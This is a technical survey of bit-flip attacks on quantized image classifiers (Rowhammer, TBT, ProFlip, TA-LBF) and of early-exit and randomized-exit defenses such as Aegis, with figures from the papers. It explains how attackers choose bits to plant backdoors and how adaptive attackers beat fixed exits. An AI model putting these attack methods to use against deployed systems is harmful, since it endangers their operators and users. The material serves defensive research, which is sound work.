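# Randomized and early-exit inference paths as moving-target defenses against weight tampering

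## Bit-flip attacks, early exits and moving targets

A bit-flip attack alters a neural network's behavior by changing a few stored bits of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A deployed model keeps millions of weights in the main memory of the computer that runs it. An attacker who flips bits there can make an image classifier no more accurate than guessing, or plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that assigns every input carrying a certain mark to a label the attacker chose. The attack happens after deployment, so inspecting the model before release cannot detect it.

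Almost every set of bit flips does next to nothing to a model, so attackers work out in advance, on their own copy, which handful of bits to flip. A moving-target defense interferes with that preparation by continually changing which bits the attacker must flip. Some designs send each input through a randomly chosen part of the network, an idea that grew out of a technique for saving computation. Others keep moving the weights around in memory.

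### What one flip does to a weight

Most of the attacks in this field aim at quantized weights, which are weights stored as small integers, usually 8 bits, instead of floating-point numbers. Quantization makes a model smaller and faster at little cost in accuracy. The scheme that Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack*, attacked in 2019 works layer by layer. The software divides the layer's largest weight by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to a whole number of steps. Memory holds that whole number in two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, in which the eight bits b7 to b0 stand for

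integer = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0.

In a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, the quantization step is about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.02 is stored as 5 steps, or 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit turns 5 into 4 and changes the weight by 0.004. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is 5 − 128 = −123, and the weight jumps from 0.02 to about −0.48. Flipping the top bit always moves the stored integer by 128 steps, slightly more than the largest weight in the layer, and this is the largest change a single flip can cause. Floating-point weights have no such limit, and one random flip in the right position of the exponent can be enough to ruin a network.

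### What Rowhammer can do, and how slowly

Rowhammer flips bits in a row of DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. A DRAM cell stores its bit as electric charge, which leaks, so the hardware refreshes it at regular intervals. Rapidly accessing one row speeds up leakage in neighboring rows, and a weak cell may lose its bit before the next refresh. The attacker does not need permission to write to the victim's data.

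Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, used Rowhammer against quantized networks on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. Only certain memory cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from one memory module to the next, so the attacker has to map them first. Mapping took about five hours for each memory bank (a module has 16), and each bank held 35,000 to 47,000 weak cells. Flipping the chosen bits then took under ten minutes for every network, whereas Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single flip could take days.

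A useful flip thus requires a bit worth changing to be stored in a cell that can be flipped. Yao and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating sturdier memory, keeping a random 0.1% of the weak cells and ignoring the rest. The attack still worked on two of four networks but missed its goal on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. ResNet-20 is the smallest of the four, so its weights fill few pages of memory and offer few places for a match.

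### Why the attacker has to choose

Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Such a small drop is unsurprising because the model has nearly 12 million weights, most of which matter little individually, and seven in eight random flips miss a weight's top bit.

Their own attack uses a gradient-ranked search to choose which bits to flip. Using a small batch of images, 256 in the ImageNet experiments, it computes how strongly the network's error responds to a change in each stored bit. In each layer in turn, it flips the highest-ranked bit, records the error and restores the bit. Then it makes the most damaging of these flips permanent and starts the next round from the damaged network. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8%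 to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes. A larger ResNet-50 needed 11.

Those counts are medians of five runs with different batches of images, and the runs can vary widely. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the five runs against one 8-bit ResNet needed from 8 to 31 flips. An increase from 13 to 20 in a single run is therefore very little evidence that a defense works.

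The 2019 result is the historical starting point, and it also ruled out the most obvious defense, which is to protect the dozen bits that can ruin a model. Yao and colleagues tried this on VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier. They found the most damaging bits, barred the attack from flipping them and attacked again, for ten rounds. The later attacks were about as strong as the first, because there are too many damaging sets of bits for protecting a short list to help.

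### Three targeted attacks: TBT, ProFlip and TA-LBF

The 2019 attack is untargeted and aims to lower accuracy on all inputs, so anyone who runs the model will soon notice. A targeted attack forces a chosen wrong label on chosen inputs, or on inputs that contain a trigger, and tries to leave predictions on other inputs unchanged. For example, *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) used 27 bit flips to make a ResNet-18 classify every hen in ImageNet as a goose, but accuracy on the other classes was 59.35%, about ten points below that of an intact ResNet-18.

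Two numbers therefore describe a targeted attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the damaged model still classifies correctly, and it indicates how hard the attack is to notice.

Three such attacks recur in tests of randomized defenses. The earliest, *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan; Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), plants a backdoor by changing only the final layer, which computes one score per class from a few hundred input values. TBT first ranks those values by how strongly they influence the target class and keeps the top few. It then designs a trigger, a small patch of pixels that drives the selected values high whenever it appears in an image. Finally, it retrains only the weights that link the selected values to the target class, using clean images with their true labels and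 patched images with the target label. The attacker then flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights.

On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering about a tenth of the image, flipping 84 of 88 million bits made the model assign 92% of patched test images to the target class. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. Rakin and colleagues could raise it to 89.1%, but only with 413 flips. With 37 flips, the attack success rate and clean accuracy were both just under 80%.

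ProFlip, from 2021, also plants a backdoor, but it can flip bits in any layer. According to *Aegis*, a paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) on a randomized early-exit defense, ProFlip finds the neurons whose output most affects the target label and builds a trigger that pushes them to large values. It then selects the weight whose change helps the attack most and the bits to flip in it. The location of that weight depends on the images the attacker optimizes with. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack 100 times on one VGG-16, with different random images each time, the chosen weight was in different layers.

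TA-LBF makes a network mislabel one chosen input without a trigger or any change to that input. It flips bits only in the final-layer weights that feed the score of the true class or the target class. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended their earlier paper on this attack in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*. They treat every bit as an unknown that is either 0 or 1 and solve for all of them together, under a cap on the number of flips, instead of picking bits one after another. One part of the loss raises the target class's score for the chosen input and lowers the true class's, while another keeps predictions on other images steady. Against an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the attack succeeded every time, with 7.37 flips on average and a 0.09% loss of accuracy on other images.

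TA-LBF needs a new set of bit flips for each victim image, and its success rate is the share of these attacks that work. This differs slightly from the success rate for TBT and ProFlip, which use one set of flips for every image that carries the patch.

Bai and colleagues also built a triggered variant, which reached 95.63% success on the same model with 3.4 flips on average. TBT needs many more flips, so holding against TBT does not show that a defense would stop the backdoor attack that needs the fewest.

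### The flip budget

The flip budget is the number of bits the attacker can flip. Any claim for a defense depends on this budget, because an attacker with enough flips can rewrite the model. Attackers have reasons to keep the number small, since physical flipping takes time and, as Bai and colleagues point out, produces suspicious activity on the machine, which a monitor may detect.

Two flip counts, 24 and 50, serve as yardsticks. Wang and colleagues cite 24 as the maximum that DeepHammer assumes, but in DeepHammer it is a result. The attack needed between 2 and 24 flips across twelve combinations of network and dataset, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet needed the most. The 2019 search needed 13 on the same architecture, but in a simulation where every bit could flip. Wang and colleagues chose 50 themselves as a generous budget. One flip took tens or even hundreds of seconds on their machine, so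 they estimated that 50 would take several hours. They carried out ten flips, enough for TBT to reach a 77.8% success rate on an undefended 32-layer ResNet. They also tested budgets up to 500, which they call unrealistic.

Neither figure is a fixed limit. Yao and colleagues' DeepHammer flipped 20 bits in 96 seconds, far faster than one flip every few minutes. Part of the difference probably comes from where the flips fall. DeepHammer flips at most one bit in each 4-kilobyte page of memory, while TBT concentrates its flips in one row of final-layer weights and has to return to the same page repeatedly. An attack that spreads its flips over many pages may be able to make more than 50.

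### Early exits

Early exit means ending inference at an intermediate layer once a classifier there is confident enough. The relevant version here is the shallow-deep network, which Yigitcan Kaya, Sanghyun Hong and Tudor Dumitras introduced in 2019. It adds small classifiers, called internal classifiers, to some hidden layers of an ordinary trained network, and an input can exit at any of them. In their version, Wang and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only the new classifiers.

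Suppose a 16-layer network has internal classifiers after layers 5, 9 and 13, and a confidence threshold of 0.95. For a given image, the first classifier gives its top label a score of 0.80, so the computation continues. The second gives its top label 0.97, so the network outputs that label and skips layers 10 to 16. If no internal classifier reaches the threshold, the network outputs the final layer's prediction.

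Early exits were introduced for reasons unrelated to security. The original purpose was to save time and energy, since easy inputs do not need every layer. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras also found that some inputs a shallow layer would classify correctly are misclassified after passing through the remaining layers, which they call overthinking.

The path is the set of weights that an input passes through in one inference. In the example, it consists of nine layers and two internal classifiers. The exit distribution is the share of inputs that leave the network at each exit. A flip outside an input's path cannot affect that input, which makes early exits appealing as a defense against TBT and TA-LBF, since both attacks flip bits only in the final layer.

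The protection is weakest in the first layers, though, because every path runs through them. In the 2019 paper, Rakin and colleagues confined the untargeted attack to one layer of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Twenty flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.6%. An early exit skips the last layer, where flips did the least harm in that test. The exit rule of a shallow-deep network is also deterministic, so the same image always leaves at the same exit, and an attacker with a copy of the network can work out which.

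### Varying the path and varying the place

A moving-target defense adds randomness at run time, and it can do so in two ways.

When the inference path varies, the weights stay in place and a random draw decides which of them an input passes through. The draw may choose among exits of one network or among several complete models. The attacker can still flip the intended bit, but cannot know whether the next inference will use it. If a flipped weight lies on the path in a fraction *p* of inferences, the flip can affect at most that fraction, because the others compute exactly what the clean model would have. An attacker will look for weights with a high *p*, and in a network with several exits the early layers have a *p* of 1. Separate models need not share any weights, but all of them must be stored.

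Repeatedly moving the weights in memory doesn't change the computation, but it keeps the attacker from knowing which bit of the model sits on a given weak cell. A flip that hits the wrong weight is close to a random flip, and a hundred random flips lower a ResNet-18's accuracy by less than a point. A flip that hits the intended weight harms every inference that uses it for as long as the corrupted value stays in memory. The weights therefore have to move again before the attacker can locate them and finish flipping bits, and DeepHammer needed only minutes for the flipping.

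### What the attacker knows

A defense that works only while it is secret is worth little, so the standard test assumes an adaptive attacker who knows everything about the defense except the random numbers drawn at run time. Wang and colleagues give their attacker the architecture, the weights, and the defense's algorithm and parameters. They assume that the random numbers have enough entropy that the attacker cannot obtain or guess them.

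An attacker could plausibly know all the weights. Yao and colleagues point out that many services run publicly available pre-trained models, and that attackers can recover private ones through side channels such as power consumption. They assume that the attacker can run a program on the victim's machine with ordinary user rights, and that the operating system is not malicious and is up to date. The attacker in these papers has no training data and optimizes the attack on a small sample of test images.

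Such an attacker knows the odds of each random draw but not its outcome. They can still mount an expected-loss attack, which optimizes the average of the attacker's loss over all random paths and settles for flips that work often enough. Wang and colleagues accordingly aim to make bit-flip attacks impractical by raising the number of flips needed, and do not claim to prevent them. Their threat model covers only flips in the model's parameters. It excludes attacks on the code that draws the random numbers, although that code typically sits in the same kind of memory.

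## Networks with fixed early exits

A shallow-deep network is the simplest early-exit defense because its exit rule is not random. Its exits should still weaken TBT and TA-LBF. Both attacks choose which bits to flip using only the final layer's output, and an image that exits earlier never reaches the flipped bits.

The benefit of an early exit depends on where the image leaves the network and where the damage is. Studies of faulty hardware have measured this one layer at a time, with random damage rather than deliberate tampering.

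### Random faults, layer by layer

In *MENDNet*, Kundu, Haque and colleagues (2024) simulated permanent memory faults in AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run neural networks. They flipped the top bit of up to half the weights in a single layer, chosen at random, and compared ordinary networks with shallow-deep versions, which have early exits. When half the weights in a VGG-16's final classifier were faulty, the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.5%, while the version with exits kept 85.42%. With faults in a layer partway through the network, the accuracies were 11.5% and 85.3%. Faults in the first layer left both versions nearly useless, at 11.5% and 17.41%, because every exit depends on that layer. When half of the first layer was faulty, the version with exits did worse than the ordinary network in five of six pairings of network and dataset.

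A VGG-16's first layer has 1,728 weights, so flipping one random bit in half of them takes 864 flips. An attacker who chooses the bits needs far fewer. Rakin and colleagues reduced a VGG-16 to random guessing with twenty flips in that layer.

The exits also lowered accuracy when the faults were too few to matter, from 92.6% for the ordinary VGG-16 to about 85.4%, probably because some images exited too early at shallow classifiers that misclassified them. Kundu and colleagues recovered nearly all of this loss by adding a second exit condition, an energy score computed from a classifier's raw outputs, which shifts when damaged weights distort those outputs. Accuracy rose to 92.26% under the final-classifier faults but stayed at 17.27% under first-layer faults.

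In *EPSILON*, Khalil and Hoque (2025) found the same weakness in approximate accelerators, which save energy by multiplying imprecisely. Their system also tries to repair the network. If no exit is confident about an image, it compares each layer's weights with statistics from the intact model and replaces outliers with normal values. With half of a layer's weights faulty, a VGG-16 kept 89.72% accuracy when the faults were in the final classifier and 25.78% when they were in the first layer. A backdoor attack would rarely trigger this repair, because a successful backdoor produces a confident wrong answer, and one confident answer at any exit skips the check.

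Khalil and Hoque also saw accuracy fall as they raised the confidence threshold on a network with a damaged final classifier, because more images reached that classifier. A defender who wants to keep images away from a corrupted final classifier therefore has to set the threshold low and accept more mistakes from the shallow classifiers.

### Attackers who ignore the exits

Wang and colleagues used the plain shallow-deep network as a baseline for Aegis, their randomized defense. They attached internal classifiers, each with one convolutional and one dense layer, to ResNet-32 and VGG-16 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes), STL-10 (larger images in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The exits lowered clean accuracy by 0.39 to 3.87 percentage points. Each attack was limited to 50 bit flips.

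The table gives the range of attack success rates over the eight combinations of model and dataset, with the mean in parentheses.

| Attack | No defense | Fixed exits, attacker ignores them | Fixed exits, attacker targets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 64.1–100% (80%) | 9.0–65.8% (38%) | 35.0–96.3% (72%) |
| TA-LBF | 51.8–100% (81%) | 0.3–71.1% (26%) | 78.2–100% (93%) |
| ProFlip | 77.4–99.1% (88%) | 19.9–75.0% (53%) | 57.8–92.4% (75%) |

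The exits helped in all 24 comparisons against attackers who prepared for a network without exits, but by very different amounts. On the VGG-16 trained on STL-10, they cut TA-LBF's success rate from 81.4% of images to 0.3%. On the ResNet-32 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, TA-LBF still succeeded on 71.1% of images. The protection was weakest on Tiny-ImageNet for both architectures. This dataset has the most classes, so the internal classifiers are probably confident less often and more images reach the corrupted final layer.

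Fixed exits weakened ProFlip the least, as expected, because it can flip bits in any layer. A flip in an early layer changes the input of every later exit, even if the attacker did not consider those exits. The protection disappeared when the attacker could flip more bits. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, ProFlip reached a success rate of almost 100% at around 200 to 300 flips without being adapted to the exits.

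### Attackers who target the exits

Wang and colleagues then tested attacks that take the exits into account. The attacker's loss includes every exit, and TBT and TA-LBF may flip bits in the last layer of each internal classifier and of the network itself. With the budget still at 50 flips, TA-LBF's mean success rate rose from 26% to 93%, and it succeeded on every image for three of the four ResNet-32 models.

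In nine of the 24 comparisons, all involving VGG-16, the model with fixed exits was easier to attack than the model with no defense. The largest gap was for TA-LBF on Tiny-ImageNet, which had a 90.4% success rate with the exits and 51.8% without them. ResNet-32 had less room to get worse because TA-LBF already succeeded on every image against the undefended versions.

The smaller gaps deserve some caution because Wang and colleagues report inconsistent figures for TA-LBF against the same undefended CIFAR-10 VGG-16, 57.6% in the basic test and 70.2% in the adaptive one. They don't explain the difference, which is far larger than the variation of under 2% they report between repeated runs.

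The adaptive attacks are also not the strongest possible, so their success rates are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. In three of the 24 comparisons, the attacker did worse by taking the exits into account. For example, TBT's success rate against the STL-10 ResNet-32 was 47.1% when the attacker ignored the exits and 35.0% when the attack included them. An attacker who knows the defense can always run the simpler attack, so 47.1% is the fairer estimate for that model.

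The exits fail mainly because images do not spread evenly over them. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, more than 75% of images leave at exits 9, 13 and 15, and exit 15 is the final layer. Many images therefore still ran through the whole network, which probably explains why TBT lost so little on that model even when the attacker ignored the exits (53.8%, against 65.9% with no defense). An informed attacker could also concentrate fifty flips on the three busiest exits, which allows about sixteen per exit instead of about three across all fifteen.

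Wang and colleagues found that the exit distribution was much the same before and after an adaptive TA-LBF bit-flip attack, so what the attacker learned about exits from a clean copy of the network still holds for the corrupted one.

TA-LBF benefits the most from a fixed exit rule. Its attacker targets a single image and can find where that image exits by running it once through a copy of the network. For that image, the network is equivalent to a shorter one without early exits, whose last layer the attacker can corrupt. It is less clear why this is sometimes easier than attacking the undefended model. One possible reason is that the internal classifiers are small and use less refined features, so fewer bit flips may be enough to change their decisions.

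### What the exits add for an attacker to use

Each internal classifier ends in a dense layer that computes one score per class, the kind of layer that TBT and TA-LBF corrupt. In a small network, the added weights can outnumber the original ones. The extra classifiers enlarged the ResNet-32 from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes, while the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 grew from 58.3 to 65.6. A bigger model also fills more pages of memory, so it has less of the protection against DeepHammer that the ResNet-20 got from its small size.

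The confidence threshold is another possible target. Wang and colleagues' attacks flip only bits in the weights, but the program must also store the threshold, most likely as a floating-point number. In the standard 32-bit format, 0.95 is 1.9 × 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 1.9 × 2¹²⁷, or about 3 × 10³⁸. No confidence score can exceed 1, so this single flip would send every image to the final layer. Flipping the next exponent bit instead makes the threshold almost zero, so every image would leave at the first internal classifier.

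This flip is harder to carry out than most, because the attacker needs a weak cell at one exact position and cannot choose among many damaging bits. A check that the threshold lies between 0 and 1 would catch the huge value but miss the tiny one. Some newer hardware does not store a threshold in memory. *ExitLUT* (2026) presents early exits for FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable logic) in which lookup tables make the exit decision without computing a confidence score. The design is meant to reduce the overhead of exits, but it also means that an attacker who wanted to move the exit point would have to corrupt the lookup tables or the layers that feed them.

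An attacker can also steer images toward or away from an exit without tampering with memory. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) presents DeepSloth, an attack that prevents early exits through imperceptible changes to the input. It adjusts the pixels until every internal classifier gives all classes nearly equal scores. Confidence is then too low for an early exit, so the image continues to the final layer.

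Hong and colleagues measured the damage by efficacy, which is close to 1 when most images leave very early and 0 when none do. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, DeepSloth reduced efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 and accuracy from 88% to 13%. A variant that favors the correct label reduced efficacy to 0.02 but kept accuracy at 81%, so a network can lose nearly all its early exits while its predictions still look normal. Their concern was wasted computation. In a system where a small device handles easy images and forwards the rest to a cloud server, the attack raised latency by a factor of 1.5 to 5.

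Ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong prediction, often exit sooner because they tend to make an internal classifier confident in a wrong label. One such attack raised the efficacy of a 56-layer ResNet from 0.52 to 0.82.

Anyone who controls the input to an early-exit network also has some control over the path. A TBT attacker already places a patch on each victim image. If the patch also kept the internal classifiers' confidence low, the attacker could make all the bit flips in the final layer, as against an undefended network. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this combination, and the evidence on whether it would work is mixed. DeepSloth is very effective when the attacker computes a new perturbation for every image, but a backdoor needs one trigger that works on all of them. A single perturbation for all images lowered the same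 VGG-16's efficacy only from 0.77 to 0.62. However, that perturbation had to be imperceptible, a limit that does not apply to a TBT patch.

Adversarial training against slowdowns, which trains the network on perturbed images, kept the VGG-16's efficacy under DeepSloth at 0.32 to 0.44 but lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to about 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose queries skip the early exits unusually often. This might detect a patch that delays exits, but it would do little against the adaptive version of TA-LBF, whose victim images are unaltered.

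## Aegis: choosing the exit at random

With a fixed exit rule, an attacker with a copy of the network can work out where each image will exit. Aegis, which Wang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2023, keeps the exits but draws a new random subset of them for every input. The attacker can still compute how likely an image is to leave at each exit, but cannot know which one the image will use next time.

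A random exit does little against bit flips in the first layers, which lie on almost every path. So Aegis also trains its internal classifiers to cope with a damaged network.

### The algorithm

The defender prepares the network once, before deployment:

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Attach an internal classifier to each chosen hidden layer.
3. Train only these classifiers, using the network's normal hidden-layer outputs and the outputs of a deliberately damaged copy.
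4. Choose a confidence threshold and the number of candidate exits, *q*.

The program then does the following for every input:

1. Draw *q* different exits at random, counting the network's final layer as one of the exits.
2. Run the input through the network and ignore the classifiers at all exits outside the draw.
3. Stop at the first drawn exit whose confidence exceeds the threshold and output its label.
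4. If no drawn exit is confident enough, output the label from the deepest one.

Suppose a network has 16 exits, the threshold is 0.95 and the network draws exits 3, 7 and 12. Exit 3 gives its top label a score of 0.80, so the computation continues. Exit 7 gives 0.97, so the network outputs that label and stops. The next draw for the same image might be exits 2, 4 and 6. If none of them reaches 0.95, the network outputs the result from exit 6.

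In the shallow-deep network, an image continues to the final layer if no internal classifier gives a high-confidence answer. In Aegis, such an image reaches the final layer only if the draw includes that layer. Otherwise, the image exits earlier with a low-confidence answer.

The value of *q* determines how random the exit is. If *q* equals the number of exits, every exit is a candidate and Aegis becomes an ordinary shallow-deep network. If *q* is 1, each exit is equally likely and confidence plays no role, so the attacker cannot predict the exit better than by chance, but many images get their label from a classifier too shallow for them. Wang and colleagues used values near the lower end: across their eight combinations of network and dataset, *q* was 3 in five cases, 4 in one and 5 in two. The threshold was 0.95 in five cases, 0.90 in two and 0.80 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

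Aegis tunes both settings on clean training data, aiming to spread images evenly over the exits and keep accuracy high. The tuning uses no attacks, so the settings are not fitted to the attacks in the tests.

Training only the classifiers was 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the whole model. Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes less than 10% of the effort of the original training if the defender accepts an accuracy loss of about two percentage points. Because the original weights stay frozen, a defender can add Aegis to a model that someone else trained. Wang and colleagues point out that retraining a whole model is infeasible without its training data. Aegis only partly avoids this problem, because the defender still needs labeled images to train the exits.

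### How often an image uses each exit

The draw gives every exit the same chance of being a candidate, but images do not leave evenly. Suppose a network has *n* exits, numbered from the shallowest, and every classifier is confident about a certain image. The image then leaves at the shallowest exit in the draw. For this to be exit *i*, the draw must include exit *i* and its other *q* − 1 exits must all come from the *n* − *i* deeper ones. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the probability is

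P(exit *i*) = C(*n* − *i*, *q* − 1) / C(*n*, *q*).

With 16 exits and *q* = 3, there are 560 possible draws. Exit 1 is the shallowest in 105 of them, so the image leaves there 18.75% of the time, against 6.25% if all exits were equally likely. The probabilities for exits 2, 3 and 4 are 16.25%, 13.9% and 11.8%, which brings the total for the first four to about 61%. The image never leaves at exit 15 or 16, because a draw of three always includes a shallower exit.

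If no classifier is confident about the image, the image leaves at the deepest exit drawn. The probabilities are then the same in reverse order, with 18.75% for the final layer and about 61% for the last four exits combined.

Most images fall between these two cases because their classifiers are unsure up to some depth and confident beyond it. The table gives the share of inferences that exit in each quarter of the network, with 16 exits and *q* = 3. An even spread would put 25% in every column.

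| Which classifiers are confident | Exits 1–4 | Exits 5–8 | Exits 9–12 | Exits 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.7% | 29.3% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Those from exit 9 on | 0.7% | 9.3% | 60.7% | 29.3% |
| None | 0.7% | 9.3% | 29.3% | 60.7% |

An even spread can therefore only come from averaging over images of different difficulty. If half the images were easy enough for every classifier and half too hard for any, the four quarters would get 30.7%, 19.3%, 19.3% and 30.7%. That is fairly even, although the spread for any individual image is far from even. The balance depends on the data, and a deployed model may receive easier or harder images than the ones its defender tuned it on.

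The average matters to an attacker who plants a backdoor for all images, but not to one who uses TA-LBF against a single image. The TA-LBF attacker can run that image through a copy of the network to find out which classifiers are confident about it. In every row of the table, one exit gets 18.75% of inferences, and that exit and its three neighbors on one side together get about 61%.

No exit can handle more than *q*/*n* of the inferences, because an image can only leave at an exit that was drawn. This limit holds for any image or dataset, but a larger *q* weakens it. With *q* = 5, the most used exit handles 31% of inferences, and the four most used exits together handle 82%.

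The limit does not apply to weights in the hidden layers, which can lie on the path to many exits. In the 16-exit example, a weight between exits 8 and 9 affects an inference only if the image leaves at exit 9 or later. That happens in 10% of inferences if every classifier is confident and in 90% if none is. A weight before the first exit affects every inference.

The formula is also why the settings have to stay in a narrow range. Wang and colleagues warn that with *q* = 8 and a threshold of 0.7, most images would leave at shallow exits, accuracy would fall sharply, and an attacker could concentrate on the most-used exits. In the 16-exit example with all classifiers confident, *q* = 8 sends half the inferences to exit 1 and 96% to the first four exits.

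A small *q* makes low-confidence answers more common. Suppose the first confident classifier for an image is at exit 13. With *q* = 3, the draw contains only shallower exits 39% of the time, and in those cases the network returns a low-confidence answer. With *q* = 5, this happens 18% of the time.

The exact values of *q* and the threshold made little difference within the range that spreads exits evenly and keeps accuracy high. When Wang and colleagues varied *q* from 2 to 4 and the threshold from 0.93 to 0.97 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, no attack success rate changed by more than about two points. They did not report success rates for *q* = 8, so the harm from a bad setting is a prediction.

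Aegis reports the exit distribution for only one model, VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. Its images spread across the exits much more evenly with the random draw than with fixed exits. CIFAR-100 is hard for this network, which misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images even without a defense, so many shallow classifiers are unsure. On an easier dataset, more images should leave at the early exits, according to the formula.

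### Training the exits on a damaged network

Training an internal classifier only on an intact network does not expose it to the distorted outputs of a damaged layer. Robust training includes such outputs. Wang and colleagues do this in two stages.

They first damage a copy of the network. Using clean images, they compute how strongly the final layer's error responds to each stored bit, and flip the bits with the largest gradients. They then recompute the gradients on the damaged copy, because the flips have changed which bits matter, and repeat the process for a set number of rounds. This resembles the search in the 2019 untargeted attack, but it flips the top-ranked bits directly instead of trying candidates and keeping the most damaging one.

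Aegis then runs the training images through both the intact network and the damaged copy. For a picture of a cat, the classifier at exit 5 receives two versions of layer 5's output, one normal and one distorted, and learns to label both as a cat. The original network's weights do not change.

The simulated flips raise the error on all images, while a backdoor has little effect on clean images and strongly distorts a layer's output when the trigger appears. Wang and colleagues chose the simulated flips because a defender does not know which attack will come. Robust training should do little against flips in the internal classifiers themselves, because it only prepares them for bad inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore tested robust training with ProFlip, which can flip bits in the layers that feed the classifiers.

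The table compares ProFlip's success rates at 50 flips with and without robust training. The random draw is active in both cases. The adaptive version of ProFlip accounts for all exits.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary ProFlip, draw only | Ordinary ProFlip, full Aegis | Adaptive ProFlip, draw only | Adaptive ProFlip, full Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 24.1% | 19.8% | 45.1% | 38.4% |
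| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 33.7% | 28.9% | 49.4% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 29.8% | 19.2% | 39.2% | 25.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 28.7% | 20.3% | 51.4% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-32, STL-10 | 36.2% | 33.9% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| VGG-16, STL-10 | 22.9% | 18.7% | 39.6% | 34.5% |
| ResNet-32, Tiny-ImageNet | 33.4% | 20.1% | 45.4% | 36.1% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 22.9% | 15.6% | 50.2% | 40.8% |

Robust training lowered the attack success rate in all 16 comparisons. Wang and colleagues report a reduction of 4 to 15 percentage points against adaptive ProFlip, but their own figures range from 3.7 to 17.7. The average reduction was about 9 points against the adaptive attack and 7 against the ordinary one.

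The random draw provides most of the protection against ordinary ProFlip. The draw alone reduced the attack's mean success rate from 53% with fixed exits to 29%, and robust training reduced it further to 22%. On the VGG-16 for STL-10, however, the draw alone did slightly worse than fixed exits (22.9% against 19.9%), and Aegis did better than fixed exits only with robust training.

### Attackers who prepare for an ordinary network

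Wang and colleagues first tested Aegis against attackers who could each flip 50 bits and did not know that the network has extra exits. TBT succeeded on 10.1% to 36.0% of triggered images, depending on the network and dataset, TA-LBF on 0.3% to 20.1% of its chosen images, and ProFlip on 15.6% to 33.9% of triggered images. The mean success rates were 17% for TBT, 10% for TA-LBF and 22% for ProFlip, compared with 38%, 26% and 53% for fixed exits.

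According to the abstract of the Aegis paper, the defense reduces attack success rates five- to tenfold. Compared with the undefended models, the mean success rate fell by a factor of about 8 for TA-LBF, but by a factor of only 4.6 for TBT and 4 for ProFlip. The smallest reduction was for TBT on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, where the rate fell by about half, from 71.1% to 36.0%.

Fixed exits did better than Aegis in four of the 24 comparisons, each time by less than four points. These were the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 and the STL-10 VGG-16, each under TBT and TA-LBF. The exit formula suggests why random exits can hurt when all the flips are in the final layer. If an image's first confident classifier is at exit 13 of 16, a fixed rule never sends it to the final layer, but Aegis with *q* = 3 does so in about 12% of inferences. An image with no confident classifier before the final layer always reaches that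 layer under a fixed rule, but does so in only 18.75% of inferences under Aegis. Random exits therefore help most on models where many images would otherwise reach the final layer, and can slightly hurt where few would. In all four cases, the fixed exits had already reduced the attack's success rate to 16.3% or less.

Extra flips did not help TBT and TA-LBF, which flip bits only in the final layer. On the VGG-16 for CIFAR-100, their success rates stayed below 13% even with 500 flips, because damage to the final layer does not affect images that exit before it. ProFlip can damage earlier layers, and its success rate rose to 58.3% at 500 flips. With fixed exits, far fewer flips were enough for almost 100%.

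The success rates are averages over random draws, which matters when an attacker can try more than once. One inference may take an undamaged path and give the right answer, while the next takes a damaged one. If an attack worked on a given image in 20% of draws, ten attempts with that image would produce at least one wrong label 89% of the time. Some of the measured success may instead come from images that fail in nearly every draw, while other images never fail. Repetition would change little for either group. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two cases.

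The Aegis paper also compares its defense with two that use binarized weights, which take only the values −1 and +1. Binarization makes untargeted attacks much harder, but it made targeted ones easier. TA-LBF succeeded on 90.7% to 100% of images against the binarized models. In one comparison, TBT needed 206 flips on an ordinary model and 50 on its binarized counterpart for a similar success rate. This is probably because each binarized weight is a single bit that one flip can change to the other value, while changing an 8-bit weight to a chosen value can take several flips. The binarized models also lost 1.2 to 11.2 points of clean accuracy.

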